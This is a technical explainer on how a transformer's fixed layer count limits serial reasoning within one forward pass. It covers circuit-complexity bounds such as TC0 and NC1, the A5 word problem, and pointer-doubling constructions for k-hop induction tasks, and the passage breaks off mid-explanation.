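# How Transformer Depth Limits the Inference Steps in One Forward Pass

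## What does a transformer's layer count have to do with how many steps it can reason?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, passes text through a stack of processing stages called layers to produce the next word or word fragment. Its designers choose the number of layers before training, and the model uses the same number for easy and hard questions. Alibaba's open model Qwen-7B has 28 layers and the larger Qwen-32B has 64, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026).

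Some problems need many steps, each building on the result of the one before. A model can write these steps into its text and read them back, but it is less clear how many it can do without writing anything down. This matters for the oversight of AI systems as well as for the theory of computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on the idea that people can supervise a language model by reading its written reasoning. That idea depends on the claim that hard reasoning has to pass through the text.

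### One forward pass

A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

Each layer then updates all the vectors, starting with *attention*, the only operation in which positions exchange information. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes attention formally. The network multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every position j, scales these scores, and applies softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Position i receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied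 by its weight. If one weight is close to one, position i in effect receives the value from a single position, and if the weights are equal, it receives the average of all the values. A layer runs several of these attention operations, called *heads*, in parallel, so a position can take information from several places at once.

After attention, a small feed-forward network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector separately. It can compute with information already in that vector, but it can't bring in information from other positions. Attention and the MLP each add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

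Models that generate text also apply a *causal mask*, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, so each position reads only from itself and earlier ones. If the question comes after the facts, the positions holding the facts can't read it and must process the facts without knowing what will be asked. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it, and runs again on the longer text.

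In a three-layer network, the answer comes from the final position's vector after layer 3. That vector depends on other positions' vectors after layer 2, which depend on vectors after layer 1, which depend on the input. Information from an input token can therefore move from one position to another at most three times before it reaches the answer. With L layers the maximum is L moves, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer prompt adds positions, which allows more parallel work, but it doesn't raise this maximum. Distance in the text doesn't matter, since the last position can read from the first token of a 10,000-token prompt in a single layer. Depth limits how many times in a row the network can read something, compute from it where to read next, and read again.

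Each newly written token enters at the bottom of the stack with all L layers ahead of it, so the count restarts. At each layer, the token's position can also read the vectors of older positions, but only as they stood after the previous layer. In layer 6, for example, it reads what they held after layer 5. A result computed in layer 20 can enter layer 1 only as a written token, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the written text as the only path from later layers back to earlier ones.

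*Chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes and reads back before it answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe it as raising the cap on serial computation from the model's depth, L, to the number of written steps, T. The architecture fixes L, but T can grow with the length of the text.

### Hops

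A *hop* is one step in a chain of look-ups where each look-up depends on the result of the one before it. "Who is the mother of the director of this film?" takes two hops, because you have to find the director before you can look up the mother. Counting how often a letter occurs in a text involves every position but no hops, and a single layer of attention can average over all the positions at once.

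*Pointer chasing* is the simplest form of the problem. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes it with an array in which each cell contains the number of another cell. The task is to start at cell 1, move to the cell whose number it contains, and repeat. If cell 1 contains 4, cell 4 contains 2 and cell 2 contains 5, three hops from cell 1 lead to cell 5. The *k-hop* version requires k hops from a given start.

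*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a task on sequences, the *k-hop induction heads task*. The one-hop task is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and return the token that followed it, a pattern-completion rule that researchers have also found in trained language models. In the paper's example, baebcabebdea, the final token is an a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to the b at position 7. The second hop starts from that b. The last b before it is at position 4 and is followed by c, so the answer to the two-hop task is c.

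The starting point of the second hop matters because a later b, at position 9, is followed by d, and a search from the end of the sequence would wrongly return d. A model would make this mistake if it wrote down only "b" as its intermediate step and then applied the one-hop rule to the lengthened text. To avoid it, the model would have to write down the position as well.

Sanford and colleagues also gave a construction that solves the task in one pass. In layer 1, every position copies the token before it. In layer 2, every position finds the most recent earlier position whose copied token matches its own token, and stores that position's number and token. In layer 3, every position looks up the position it stored and copies what that position stored in layer 2. The table shows the example at each layer, with position numbers in brackets and a dash where there is nothing to find.

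| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| Layer 1: preceding token | – | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e |
| Layer 2: one hop away | – | – | – | a (2) | – | e (3) | c (5) | b (4) | e (8) | – | b (9) | b (7) |
| Layer 3: two hops away | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | a (2) | b (4) | – | e (8) | c (5) |

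### Width

A layer of attention moves a limited amount of information. Kolaitis and Sengupta define the *width* of a transformer as H × d × p, where H is the number of heads, d the length of the vectors and p the *precision*, or the number of bits used for each number. Some papers take d to be the length of the vector inside one head. Ma and Sojoudi's *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) interprets this product as the number of bits that one layer of attention can deliver to a single position. By this measure, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number could deliver at most 65,536 bits to a position. Theorists usually let the precision grow with the logarithm of the prompt length, which leaves enough bits to store the address of a position. For example, ten bits can number about a thousand tokens.

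Depth limits what a transformer can compute only if its width is also limited. Sanford and colleagues allow the MLP to compute any function of a single vector, so their results depend only on how positions communicate. Under that assumption, if a vector could be as long as the whole input, extra layers would be unnecessary, because one position could collect the entire text and the MLP could do the rest. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, therefore model a transformer as a group of players who each hold part of the input. Each attention layer is one round of messages of bounded size, and the MLPs are the players' private calculations between rounds.

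### One step per layer?

The obvious guess is that a transformer with L layers can take at most L reasoning steps in one forward pass. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024), which proposes replacing written reasoning with a smaller number of dense vectors, follows the same logic. It estimates that if a task needs D steps, one pass covers L of them, and about D/L additional vectors, generated one after another, cover the rest. For questions about networks of linked facts, *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) argues that each attention layer extends what a node can draw on by at most one hop, so k hops in practice take k layers. Complexity theory doesn't support this argument for the one to three hops in the paper's experiments, because no theorem rules out a constant depth when k is a small fixed number.

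The guess underestimates what the architecture permits. In the table, position 7 did the second look-up in layer 2, while position 12 did its own first look-up. In layer 3, position 12 copied the result instead of doing the second look-up itself. Repeating this step, called pointer doubling, lets a few layers follow a chain much longer than the number of layers. The argument for one hop per layer assumes that information travels only along the links of the graph, but Sanford and colleagues note that transformers don't have this restriction. A position can read from any earlier position and copy the pointer stored there.

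The guess usually overestimates how many steps real networks can do. Even the worked example needed three layers for two hops, because layer 1 only copied neighbouring tokens. Training can reduce the number of steps much further. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained an eight-layer network on path-finding problems with only the final answer as feedback, and it learned strategies of at most three *latent steps*, which are steps carried out in the network's activations without written text.

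### Capacity, learning and behaviour

Pointer doubling and the eight-layer result are compatible because they answer different questions. Pointer doubling concerns *capacity*, or whether any setting of the weights at a given depth and width computes the task. The eight-layer result concerns *learning*, or whether training finds such a setting. A third question is the *behaviour* of a particular trained model on the prompts people give it, some of which differ from its training data. Xu and colleagues found that learning and behaviour also differ, since their fine-tuned language models could carry out longer chains at test time than they could learn when trained directly on chains of that length.

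If no setting of the weights can do a task, no training method or prompt will change that. This is why the limits that He and colleagues prove hold for every transformer, however its weights were set. If some setting can do the task, training may still fail to find it. Sanford and colleagues did train small networks that solved their task, but they list a theoretical account of how networks learn such solutions as an open problem. A trained model's failure is therefore weak evidence that the task is beyond its capacity. Reliable success is strong evidence that the task is within its capacity, at least for inputs of the size tested.

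Theorists state claims about capacity as bounds. One three-layer network that performs two hops, like the construction above, is enough to prove an *upper bound* of three on the depth the task requires. A *lower bound* is a proof that fewer layers are not enough, and it is usually much harder because it has to cover every possible setting of the weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same asymmetry when they measure the depth of real models in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple operations. Any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound, but finding the shallowest one is probably intractable. Researchers also use "upper bound" in a different sense, for a proof that everything a certain kind of transformer can compute falls inside some known class of problems. Most theorems about transformers without chain of thought take this form.

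Many of these theorems fix the depth and let the input grow. For inputs of a single length, a lookup table with the right answer to every possible input solves any task without reasoning, but its size grows exponentially with that length. An impossibility claim therefore needs a limit on size, usually set by holding the number of layers constant, increasing the prompt length n, and determining how fast the width must grow to keep up. Chen and colleagues call a transformer small if its width grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and large if it grows at least as fast as some fixed power. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) observes that constant depth matches practice. The unlimited prompt is an idealisation, which Kolaitis and Sengupta compare to a finite automaton's ability to process strings of any length. They point out that real models have a maximum prompt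 length, for instance 256,000 tokens.

Chen and colleagues proved that a text-generating transformer with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence once the prompt is long enough relative to the model's width. For Qwen-7B, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* puts the required prompt length at a number with roughly 2.5 × 10³⁴ digits, while the prompts in the paper's benchmarks ran to between a hundred and a thousand tokens. The theorem shows that a fixed stack of layers has a limit, but experiments are needed to find where that limit lies for a model in use at ordinary prompt lengths.

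## What can no fixed number of layers compute?

Most proofs about a fixed number of layers compare the transformer with a Boolean circuit, which is a network of simple gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the comparison fits because a transformer, like a circuit of fixed depth, processes all positions in parallel and finishes after a fixed number of stages. Grammars and automata, the older tools for such questions, suit machines that read one symbol at a time.

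### Circuits and their classes

A circuit passes a string of bits through gates, without loops, until one gate produces the output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A *majority gate* outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's *size* is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes when every gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready.

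Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem on strings of every length needs a *circuit family*, with one circuit for each length n. Theorists classify problems by how fast circuit size and depth must grow with n. The classes below all limit size to a polynomial in n, meaning at most some fixed power of n.

| Class | Resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | add two n-bit numbers |
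| TC0 | constant depth; the same gates and majority gates | decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s (*parity*) |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log n; AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs | evaluate a Boolean formula such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0) |
| LOGSPACE, often written L | a program with working memory proportional to log n | decide whether a path joins two nodes of an undirected graph |
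| NL | the same memory, plus the ability to guess | decide whether a path leads from one node to another in a directed graph |

Memory proportional to log n can hold a few counters or node addresses, but not a list of the nodes already visited. An NL program may guess which edge to follow at each step, and it solves the problem if, whenever a path exists, some sequence of guesses finds one.

Each class in the table contains the one above it. AC0 and TC0 are the only neighbouring classes proven to differ, because no AC0 circuit can compute majority. Any other neighbouring pair might turn out to be equal. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even proven that TC0 differs from P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

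### Why one forward pass stays inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Here, logarithmic precision means that the whole vector at each position uses at most c log n bits, where n is the length of the prompt and c is a constant. That is too few bits to store the entire prompt.

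The proof uses the fact that a circuit can store any function of a short enough input as a lookup table. A string of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible values, so the table needs one AND gate for each value and one OR gate for each output bit. Together with the NOT gates, these make a circuit of depth 3. With 1,024 tokens and c = 2, the input has 20 bits and the table has 1,024² = 1,048,576 rows. The depth stays at 3 however complicated the function is, because the circuit only looks up the answer.

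The simulation then rebuilds the transformer piece by piece.

1. At each position, a lookup table converts the token and its position number into the starting vector. This takes depth 3.
2. For each pair of positions i and j, a lookup table computes the attention score between their vectors. All pairs run in parallel, so this again takes depth 3.
3. For each position i, a circuit adds up its n scores to get the total by which attention divides them. Let a be the depth of this addition.
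4. For each pair, a lookup table multiplies j's vector by its share of the total, in depth 3.
5. A second addition, also of depth a, sums these weighted vectors at position i.
6. A lookup table takes the results of all the heads and the old vector at position i and returns the new vector. It stands in for the MLP and everything else in the layer, and takes depth 3.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have depth 9 + 2a, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. For 28 layers that is 255 + 56a, regardless of prompt length. The number of gates grows with the prompt, but only polynomially, because there are n² pairs and each table has polynomial size. Adding filler tokens doesn't get around the depth limit if their number is polynomial in n.

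Only the additions need majority gates. Adding floating-point numbers is complicated because they can differ enormously in scale. Merrill and Sabharwal convert each number to an integer by shifting it according to its exponent. An exponent with O(log n) bits is at most polynomially large, so the integers have polynomially many bits, and TC0 circuits can add n such integers exactly. The construction then rounds the sum to the original precision.

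Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a stronger version, in which a single program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any n. Without this condition, called *uniformity*, a circuit family could use an unrelated circuit for each length, with built-in answers that no program could compute. Uniformity makes it possible to compare the circuits with ordinary programs.

The proof does not depend on the particular form of softmax or the MLP, so the same limit applies to any architecture that combines small vectors by weighted sums a fixed number of times. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit comes from parallelism in general, and that any architecture as easy to train in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

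Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that a sum is computed exactly and then rounded once. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Li and colleagues proved the TC0 limit for fixed-point numbers with rounding at every step, but left the question open for floating-point numbers with logarithmic precision.

### Constant precision and AC0

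In practice, the number of bits used to store each number doesn't grow with the prompt. Li and colleagues showed that if this number of bits is constant and the hardware rounds after each addition, the transformer can compute only functions in the smaller class AC0, even if the length of its vectors grows polynomially with the prompt.

The argument is about the running total during a long addition. With a constant number of bits, the total can take only a fixed number of values. For example, if these are the whole numbers from 0 to 15 and anything larger rounds down to 15, the total stays at 15 after fifteen 1s. Adding sixteen 1s then gives the same result as adding seventeen.

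The general proof uses the fact that rounded addition preserves order. If one running total is at least as large as another, adding the same number to both won't change that. To track parity, the total would have to alternate between two values each time a 1 arrives, but order-preserving addition can't turn the smaller value into the larger and the larger into the smaller. More generally, no block of inputs can rearrange a set of totals among themselves. Automata with this property are called *counter-free*, and by classical theorems AC0 circuits can simulate them.

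The upper bound depends on when the network rounds. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, also kept the precision constant, but assumed that the network computes each attention average exactly and then rounds it. Their upper bound is a logic that lies strictly inside TC0 but can count. It can express that a string has as many 0s as 1s, which no AC0 circuit can decide, but not that a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s.

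For the prompts people use, TC0 is probably the better guide. Li and colleagues successfully trained networks that use 16-bit numbers to do modular addition, and explained that 16 bits act like logarithmic precision at their sequence lengths. The base-2 logarithm of the sequence length reaches 16 only at 65,536 tokens.

### What constant depth is good for

He and colleagues list counting, adding n numbers, multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC0, which constant-depth circuits can solve. People usually do some of these tasks one step at a time.

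One layer can compute parity, even though the obvious method, which reads the string from left to right and flips a bit at every 1, takes n dependent steps. The order of the 1s doesn't matter, so attention can get the fraction of 1s by averaging, and the MLP can work out from this fraction and n whether the count is odd.

Shortcuts can exist even when the order of the steps matters. For example, each move in a list might either rotate a triangle by a third of a turn or flip it over. A rotation after a flip goes the opposite way, so swapping two moves can change the triangle's final orientation. Two rounds of counting are still enough to find that orientation. In the first, each position in the list counts the flips before it to determine whether its own rotation runs forwards or backwards. In the second, the circuit adds the forward rotations, subtracts the backward ones, and counts all the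 flips.

The moves of the triangle form a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The *word problem* of a group is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. The triangle's group is *solvable*, meaning it breaks down into a fixed number of levels that each need only counting. The word problem of every solvable group is in TC0. A trained network may still fail to learn the shortcut, as He and colleagues found with a solvable group of 60 elements.

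TC0 also describes the power of transformers quite closely. Li and colleagues showed that fixed-depth transformers whose vectors can grow polynomially with the input length can solve every problem in TC0 with logarithmic precision, and every problem in AC0 with constant precision. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2d layers that computes the output of any threshold circuit of depth d, given a description of the circuit and its input in the prompt.

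### The A5 word problem

A5 is the smallest group that is not solvable. It consists of the 60 *even* permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. It is also the group of rotations that map an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty faces, onto itself. The word problem of A5 is therefore to find which of 60 orientations the icosahedron is in after n such rotations.

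A balanced tree solves this in logarithmic depth by multiplying neighbouring elements in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. This puts the problem in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is also complete for NC1, meaning that a very simple circuit can translate any NC1 problem into a product of A5 elements.

Barrington's construction represents "false" by the identity, which moves nothing, and "true" by a permutation that moves five objects around in a single cycle. To compute x AND y, it uses one such cycle σ for x and another, τ, for y, and forms the product σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹. If x is false, σ and its inverse are both replaced by the identity, so τ and τ⁻¹ cancel out. The same happens with σ and σ⁻¹ if y is false. If both are true, the product is a new permutation, and in A5 you can choose σ and τ so that it is again a cycle of all five objects. It can therefore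 represent "true" in the next AND. Each level of nesting makes the product about four times as long, so a formula of logarithmic depth becomes a product of polynomial length.

The same trick fails in a solvable group. In the triangle's symmetry group, σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹ is always a rotation, and rotations commute, so a second level of nesting gives the identity whatever the inputs.

If TC0 circuits could solve the A5 word problem, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the A5 word problem for sequences of every length.

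### Formulas and graphs

Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating a Boolean formula given as part of the input is also complete for NC1, so the same assumption rules it out for a fixed number of layers. The circuit value problem, in which several gates can reuse the same intermediate result, is harder still. It is complete for P, and Li and colleagues note that a constant-depth solution would place all of P inside TC0.

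Graph connectivity is at least as hard as the A5 word problem. A sequence of n permutations from A5 can be drawn as a graph with n + 1 columns of five nodes, where the i-th permutation determines which node in column i connects to which node in the next column. The graph then consists of five separate paths, and a node in the first column connects to a node in the last exactly when the product of the permutations maps the first node's position to the last node's position. Each edge depends on a single element of the input, so building the graph takes hardly any computation. A fixed-depth network that decided connectivity would therefore also solve the A5 word problem. This holds whether or not the edges are directed.

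Each of the five paths is also a chain of n hops, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed number of layers can follow a pointer chain whose length grows in proportion to the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that undirected connectivity is complete for LOGSPACE, so no fixed number of layers can compute it if TC0 ≠ LOGSPACE. This is a weaker assumption than TC0 ≠ NC1, because LOGSPACE contains NC1. Directed connectivity is complete for NL, so assuming TC0 ≠ NL is enough to rule it out.

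### What is proved and what is assumed

In 1984 Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof that no AC0 circuit computes parity, and the proof relies on no conjecture. The result also rules out AC0 circuits for the A5 word problem. If one particular half-turn of the icosahedron stands for 1 and no rotation stands for 0, the product is the identity exactly when the number of 1s is even, so an AC0 circuit for the word problem would also compute parity. A5 sequences translate into graphs, so connectivity isn't in AC0 either. The table shows what this implies for a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

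| Problem | Constant precision, rounding at each step (AC0) | Logarithmic precision (TC0) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-bit numbers | possible | possible |
| Parity | impossible | possible |
| A5 word problem | impossible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Boolean formula evaluation | impossible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Undirected connectivity | impossible | impossible if TC0 ≠ LOGSPACE |
| Directed connectivity | impossible | impossible if TC0 ≠ NL |

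The right-hand column still depends on conjectures because the standard proof technique for AC0 doesn't carry over to majority gates. The technique fixes most of the input bits at random. An AND gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 0 and become constant, and an OR gate with many inputs will almost certainly receive a 1 and become constant, so the circuit becomes trivial while parity still depends on the remaining bits. A majority gate usually doesn't become constant, because the fixed 0s and 1s roughly balance. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that the difficulty extends to transformers, since a proof that transformers without a causal mask fail at some task would also yield limits on a family of constant-depth circuits that current methods can't handle.

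### Worst-case failure and the ceiling of a task

If no TC0 circuit family solves a problem, every family makes mistakes on some inputs, but one might still be right on 99.9% of them. To account for this, He and colleagues defined the *ceiling* of a task for a given distribution of inputs. The ceiling at depth d and size exponent s is the highest accuracy of any circuit with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates, which may use random bits. Because d and s are fixed before n grows, the circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, which rules out a lookup table of all the answers.

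They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial* if no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit family is right on every input. The term comes from Li and colleagues, and the input distribution plays no part in it.
- It is *average-case serial* if the ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin, for every d and s, once n is large enough.
- It is *maximally serial* if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

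The word problem for the group A5, which asks for the product of a sequence of elements, can be inherently serial even when it is easy on almost all inputs. Suppose that, except with probability 2⁻ⁿ, at most three elements of a length-n sequence differ from the identity. A constant-depth threshold circuit can find those three by counting and multiply them with a lookup table, so its accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. The task is still inherently serial if TC0 ≠ NC1, because no such circuit can also solve all the rare sequences with many non-identity elements.

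For S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, a fixed-depth circuit can count the odd permutations in the sequence to find whether the product is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates. With uniformly random inputs, its accuracy is at most about 1/60, twice that of guessing among all 120. Because the circuit can beat guessing, the task is average-case serial but not maximally serial.

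This shortcut doesn't help with A5, because all 60 of its elements are even permutations. He and colleagues bound accuracy on uniformly random A5 sequences at 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, plus a vanishing term.

How serial a problem is also depends on precision. Parity is maximally serial with constant precision, where the relevant circuits are in AC0, but not serial at all with logarithmic precision. The proof of the constant-precision result needs no conjecture.

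### The assumption behind 1/60

The A5 ceiling depends on a conjecture slightly stronger than the usual one, TC0 ≠ NC1. The usual conjecture implies that every TC0 circuit family fails on the A5 word problem at infinitely many lengths, while He and colleagues assume that it fails at every sufficiently large length. Under the usual conjecture, their ceiling would hold at infinitely many lengths instead of at all large ones. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola had already proved a closely related result in 2013.

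For products in A5, worst-case failure implies failure on random inputs, which isn't normally true of other problems. The implication holds because a circuit can convert any hard sequence into a random one. Given g₁, …, gₙ, choose random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ. The new sequence is uniformly random whatever the original was. In its product, the inner h's cancel, leaving h₀⁻¹ · (g₁⋯gₙ) · hₙ, so the circuit can use h₀ and hₙ to recover the original product.

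Now suppose a TC0 circuit is right on random sequences slightly more often than 1 time in 60. You could disguise a given sequence many times, run the circuit on all the versions in parallel and undo the disguises. The correct answer might not be the most common result, since the circuit could make one particular mistake more often. But after the disguises, the pattern of mistakes relative to the correct answer is the same for every sequence, so a circuit can store that pattern as a table and find the candidate that fits. In A5 only one candidate can fit, because the group has no smaller normal subgroup, apart from the trivial one, across which the pattern could be constant. This gives a TC0 circuit that is right on every sequence, which contradicts the assumption. In S5 the last step fails, because the pattern can be constant across all the even permutations.

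The limit applies to any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times. He et al. use this fact to derive their theorems about erasing a model's chain of thought.

### Why none of this gives a hop count

Like Chen and colleagues' theorem, these limits apply only once the prompt is long enough, so they don't give a maximum number of hops for a 28-layer model on a 1,000-token prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a transformer might easily solve such problems when n is small.

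In the A5 word problem, a balanced tree can multiply 262,144 elements in 18 rounds, because 2¹⁸ = 262,144. If each layer carried out one round, about 18 layers would be enough for a 256,000-token prompt. So even if TC0 ≠ NC1, a 28-layer network could in principle solve the problem on every input that fits into its context. The conjecture implies only that the network would fail on some longer input, and it doesn't specify the length.

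The constants in the proofs cause a similar problem. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. For a 1,024-token prompt, where log n is 10, the constant c in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would have to be about 6,554, and a single lookup table would need at least 2^65,536 rows. That is still polynomial in n, so the theorem holds, but it places no practical limit on what the network computes at that length. A circuit that carried out the arithmetic directly would be far smaller, but its depth would still be a multiple of L, which doesn't translate into a number of hops.

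We also can't use these classes to show that a particular model can solve a problem. Division is in TC0, so some fixed number of layers is enough for numbers of any length, but the model may have fewer layers than that.

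## How can a few layers follow a long chain?

Pointer doubling combines stored jumps into longer ones. Suppose every position in a text has stored the address of the position one hop away. Each position can then read the address stored there, which is two hops away. If all positions do this at once, repeating the step with the new addresses gives four hops, then eight. Ten steps cover 1,024 hops, and twenty cover about a million.

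### The k-hop construction

Sanford and colleagues used this method to prove that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can solve the k-hop induction heads task, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The transformer has a causal mask and one attention head per layer. The length of its vectors doesn't grow with the prompt length or k, and the number of bits per entry grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length.

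The first two layers are the same as in the two-hop example, so after layer 2 each position has stored the address of the position one hop away. From layer 3 on, each position reads the vector at its stored address and replaces that address with the one stored there. After layer ℓ, the stored address is that of the position 2^(ℓ−2) hops away.

For example, the text abcabdcedebadebacbadc has 21 letters at positions 0 to 20, counting from 0 this time. The last letter is a c, and the previous c is at position 16, so the first hop leads to position 17. The letter there is a b, and the b before it is at position 14, so the second hop leads to position 15. The full chain is 20, 17, 15, 12, 9, 8, 6, 3, 1. It ends after eight hops because there is no b before position 1. The answer to the eight-hop task is therefore b, the letter at position 1.

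The table shows the address that each position on the chain stores after each layer, with a dash where the chain runs out.

| | Jump length | Position 20 (c) | 17 (b) | 15 (a) | 12 (d) | 9 (e) | 8 (d) | 6 (c) | 3 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 1 hop | 17 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | 2 hops | 15 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Layer 4 | 4 hops | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
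| Layer 5 | 8 hops | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

In layer 5, position 20 reads from position 9, which is four hops away. Position 9 has already stored the letter b and the address 1, which is four hops further along the chain. Five layers are therefore enough for eight hops. A network that followed the chain one hop per layer would need nine layers, one to copy the preceding tokens and eight for the hops.

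Doubling saves layers by doing more work in parallel. The answer depends on all eight entries in the row for layer 2, four entries in the row for layer 3 (positions 20, 15, 9 and 6) and two in the row for layer 4 (positions 20 and 9). Adding the final look-up makes 15, compared with eight to follow the chain by hand. The network also calculates useless jumps, such as the two-hop jump from position 17, because the early layers have no information about which positions the answer will depend on.

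### Chains whose length is not a power of two

For other values of k, each position keeps a second, running address, which starts as the position's own address. In every layer from layer 3 on, the position looks up the vector at the end of its current jump. If k's binary representation has a 1 for that jump length, the position copies the running address it finds there. Otherwise it keeps its own. The same look-up provides the address for the next, longer jump, so one head is enough.

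For example, 5 is 101 in binary, which means one jump of four hops and one of one hop. Starting from position 20, the steps are:

- In layer 3, the one-hop jump leads to position 17. The digit for one hop is 1, so position 20 copies the running address there, which is still 17.
- In layer 4, the two-hop jump leads to position 15. The digit for two hops is 0, so the running address stays at 17.
- In layer 5, the four-hop jump leads to position 9. The digit for four hops is 1, so position 20 copies the running address there. After layer 4 this is position 8, one hop from position 9.

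Position 8 is five hops from position 20. The network's weights encode the binary digits of k, so a network built this way works for only one value of k.

This took five layers, although ⌊log₂ 5⌋ + 2 is four. The proof in the February 2024 version of the paper omits the extra layer by pairing most binary digits with a jump half the required length, so for k = 5 its method stops three hops from the start instead of five. The formula holds when k is a power of two, because the doubled jump is then the answer. Any other k needs one more layer, so the general count is ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling can't do better, because no address stored after layer ℓ is more than 2^(ℓ−2) hops away. The networks that Sanford and colleagues trained fit the corrected count, with five layers handling up to eight hops.

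The construction needs very little width. Each position stores its own token, two addresses, and the tokens at those addresses. In a prompt of 1,024 positions with four different tokens, an address takes 10 bits and a token takes 2, so each position stores 26 bits.

It also needs few layers at realistic prompt lengths. If every hop leads to an earlier position, a chain in a 256,000-token prompt has at most 255,999 hops, and 20 layers are enough to follow it. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 layers. So an ordinary model's depth doesn't prevent it from following even the longest chain that fits in the prompt, although training may not produce the right weights.

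This construction depends on the direction of the chain, however. In the induction heads task, hops never lead to a later position, so the causal mask doesn't block them. If a fact early in the prompt points to a later one, the early position can't attend to the later position, and the construction doesn't work without changes.

### How attention reads from one address

Doubling requires a position to read from exactly one other position, but softmax gives every position some weight. The network therefore has to make one attention score much larger than the others.

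*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) directs a query to a single address by assigning the positions to equally spaced points on a circle. The dot product of two points is largest when they coincide, so a query that encodes an address scores highest at that address. With 1,000 points, the two neighbouring positions score only about 0.00002 less. The network therefore multiplies all scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square of the sequence length, which leaves so little weight on the other positions that the MLP can ignore it. Factors of this size are one reason theorists let the precision grow with the logarithm of the prompt length.

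In layer 2, several earlier positions may match, and the head must attend to the most recent one. It can do this by adding to each score a small bonus that increases with the position number. The bonus ranks later matches above earlier ones but is too small to raise a non-matching position above a match.

### Rounds of communication

Pointer doubling is one parallel algorithm that transformers can run. To find out which others they can run, Sanford and colleagues compared transformers with *massively parallel computation*, a theoretical model of data processing on clusters of computers. In this model, many machines each hold a small part of the input. In every round, each machine can calculate any function of the data in its memory, then all machines exchange messages at the same time. No machine may send or receive more in a round than fits in its memory. Algorithms are measured by how many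 rounds they take, regardless of how much each machine calculates.

A transformer fits this model if we treat each position as a machine and its vector as the machine's memory. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can run any algorithm that takes R rounds, if each machine's memory is small compared with the input.

The hard part of the proof is delivering the messages. A machine receives its messages separately, but an attention head returns an average of everything it reads. If positions 1 and 3 both send a message to position 2, position 2 receives a vector that is half one message and half the other.

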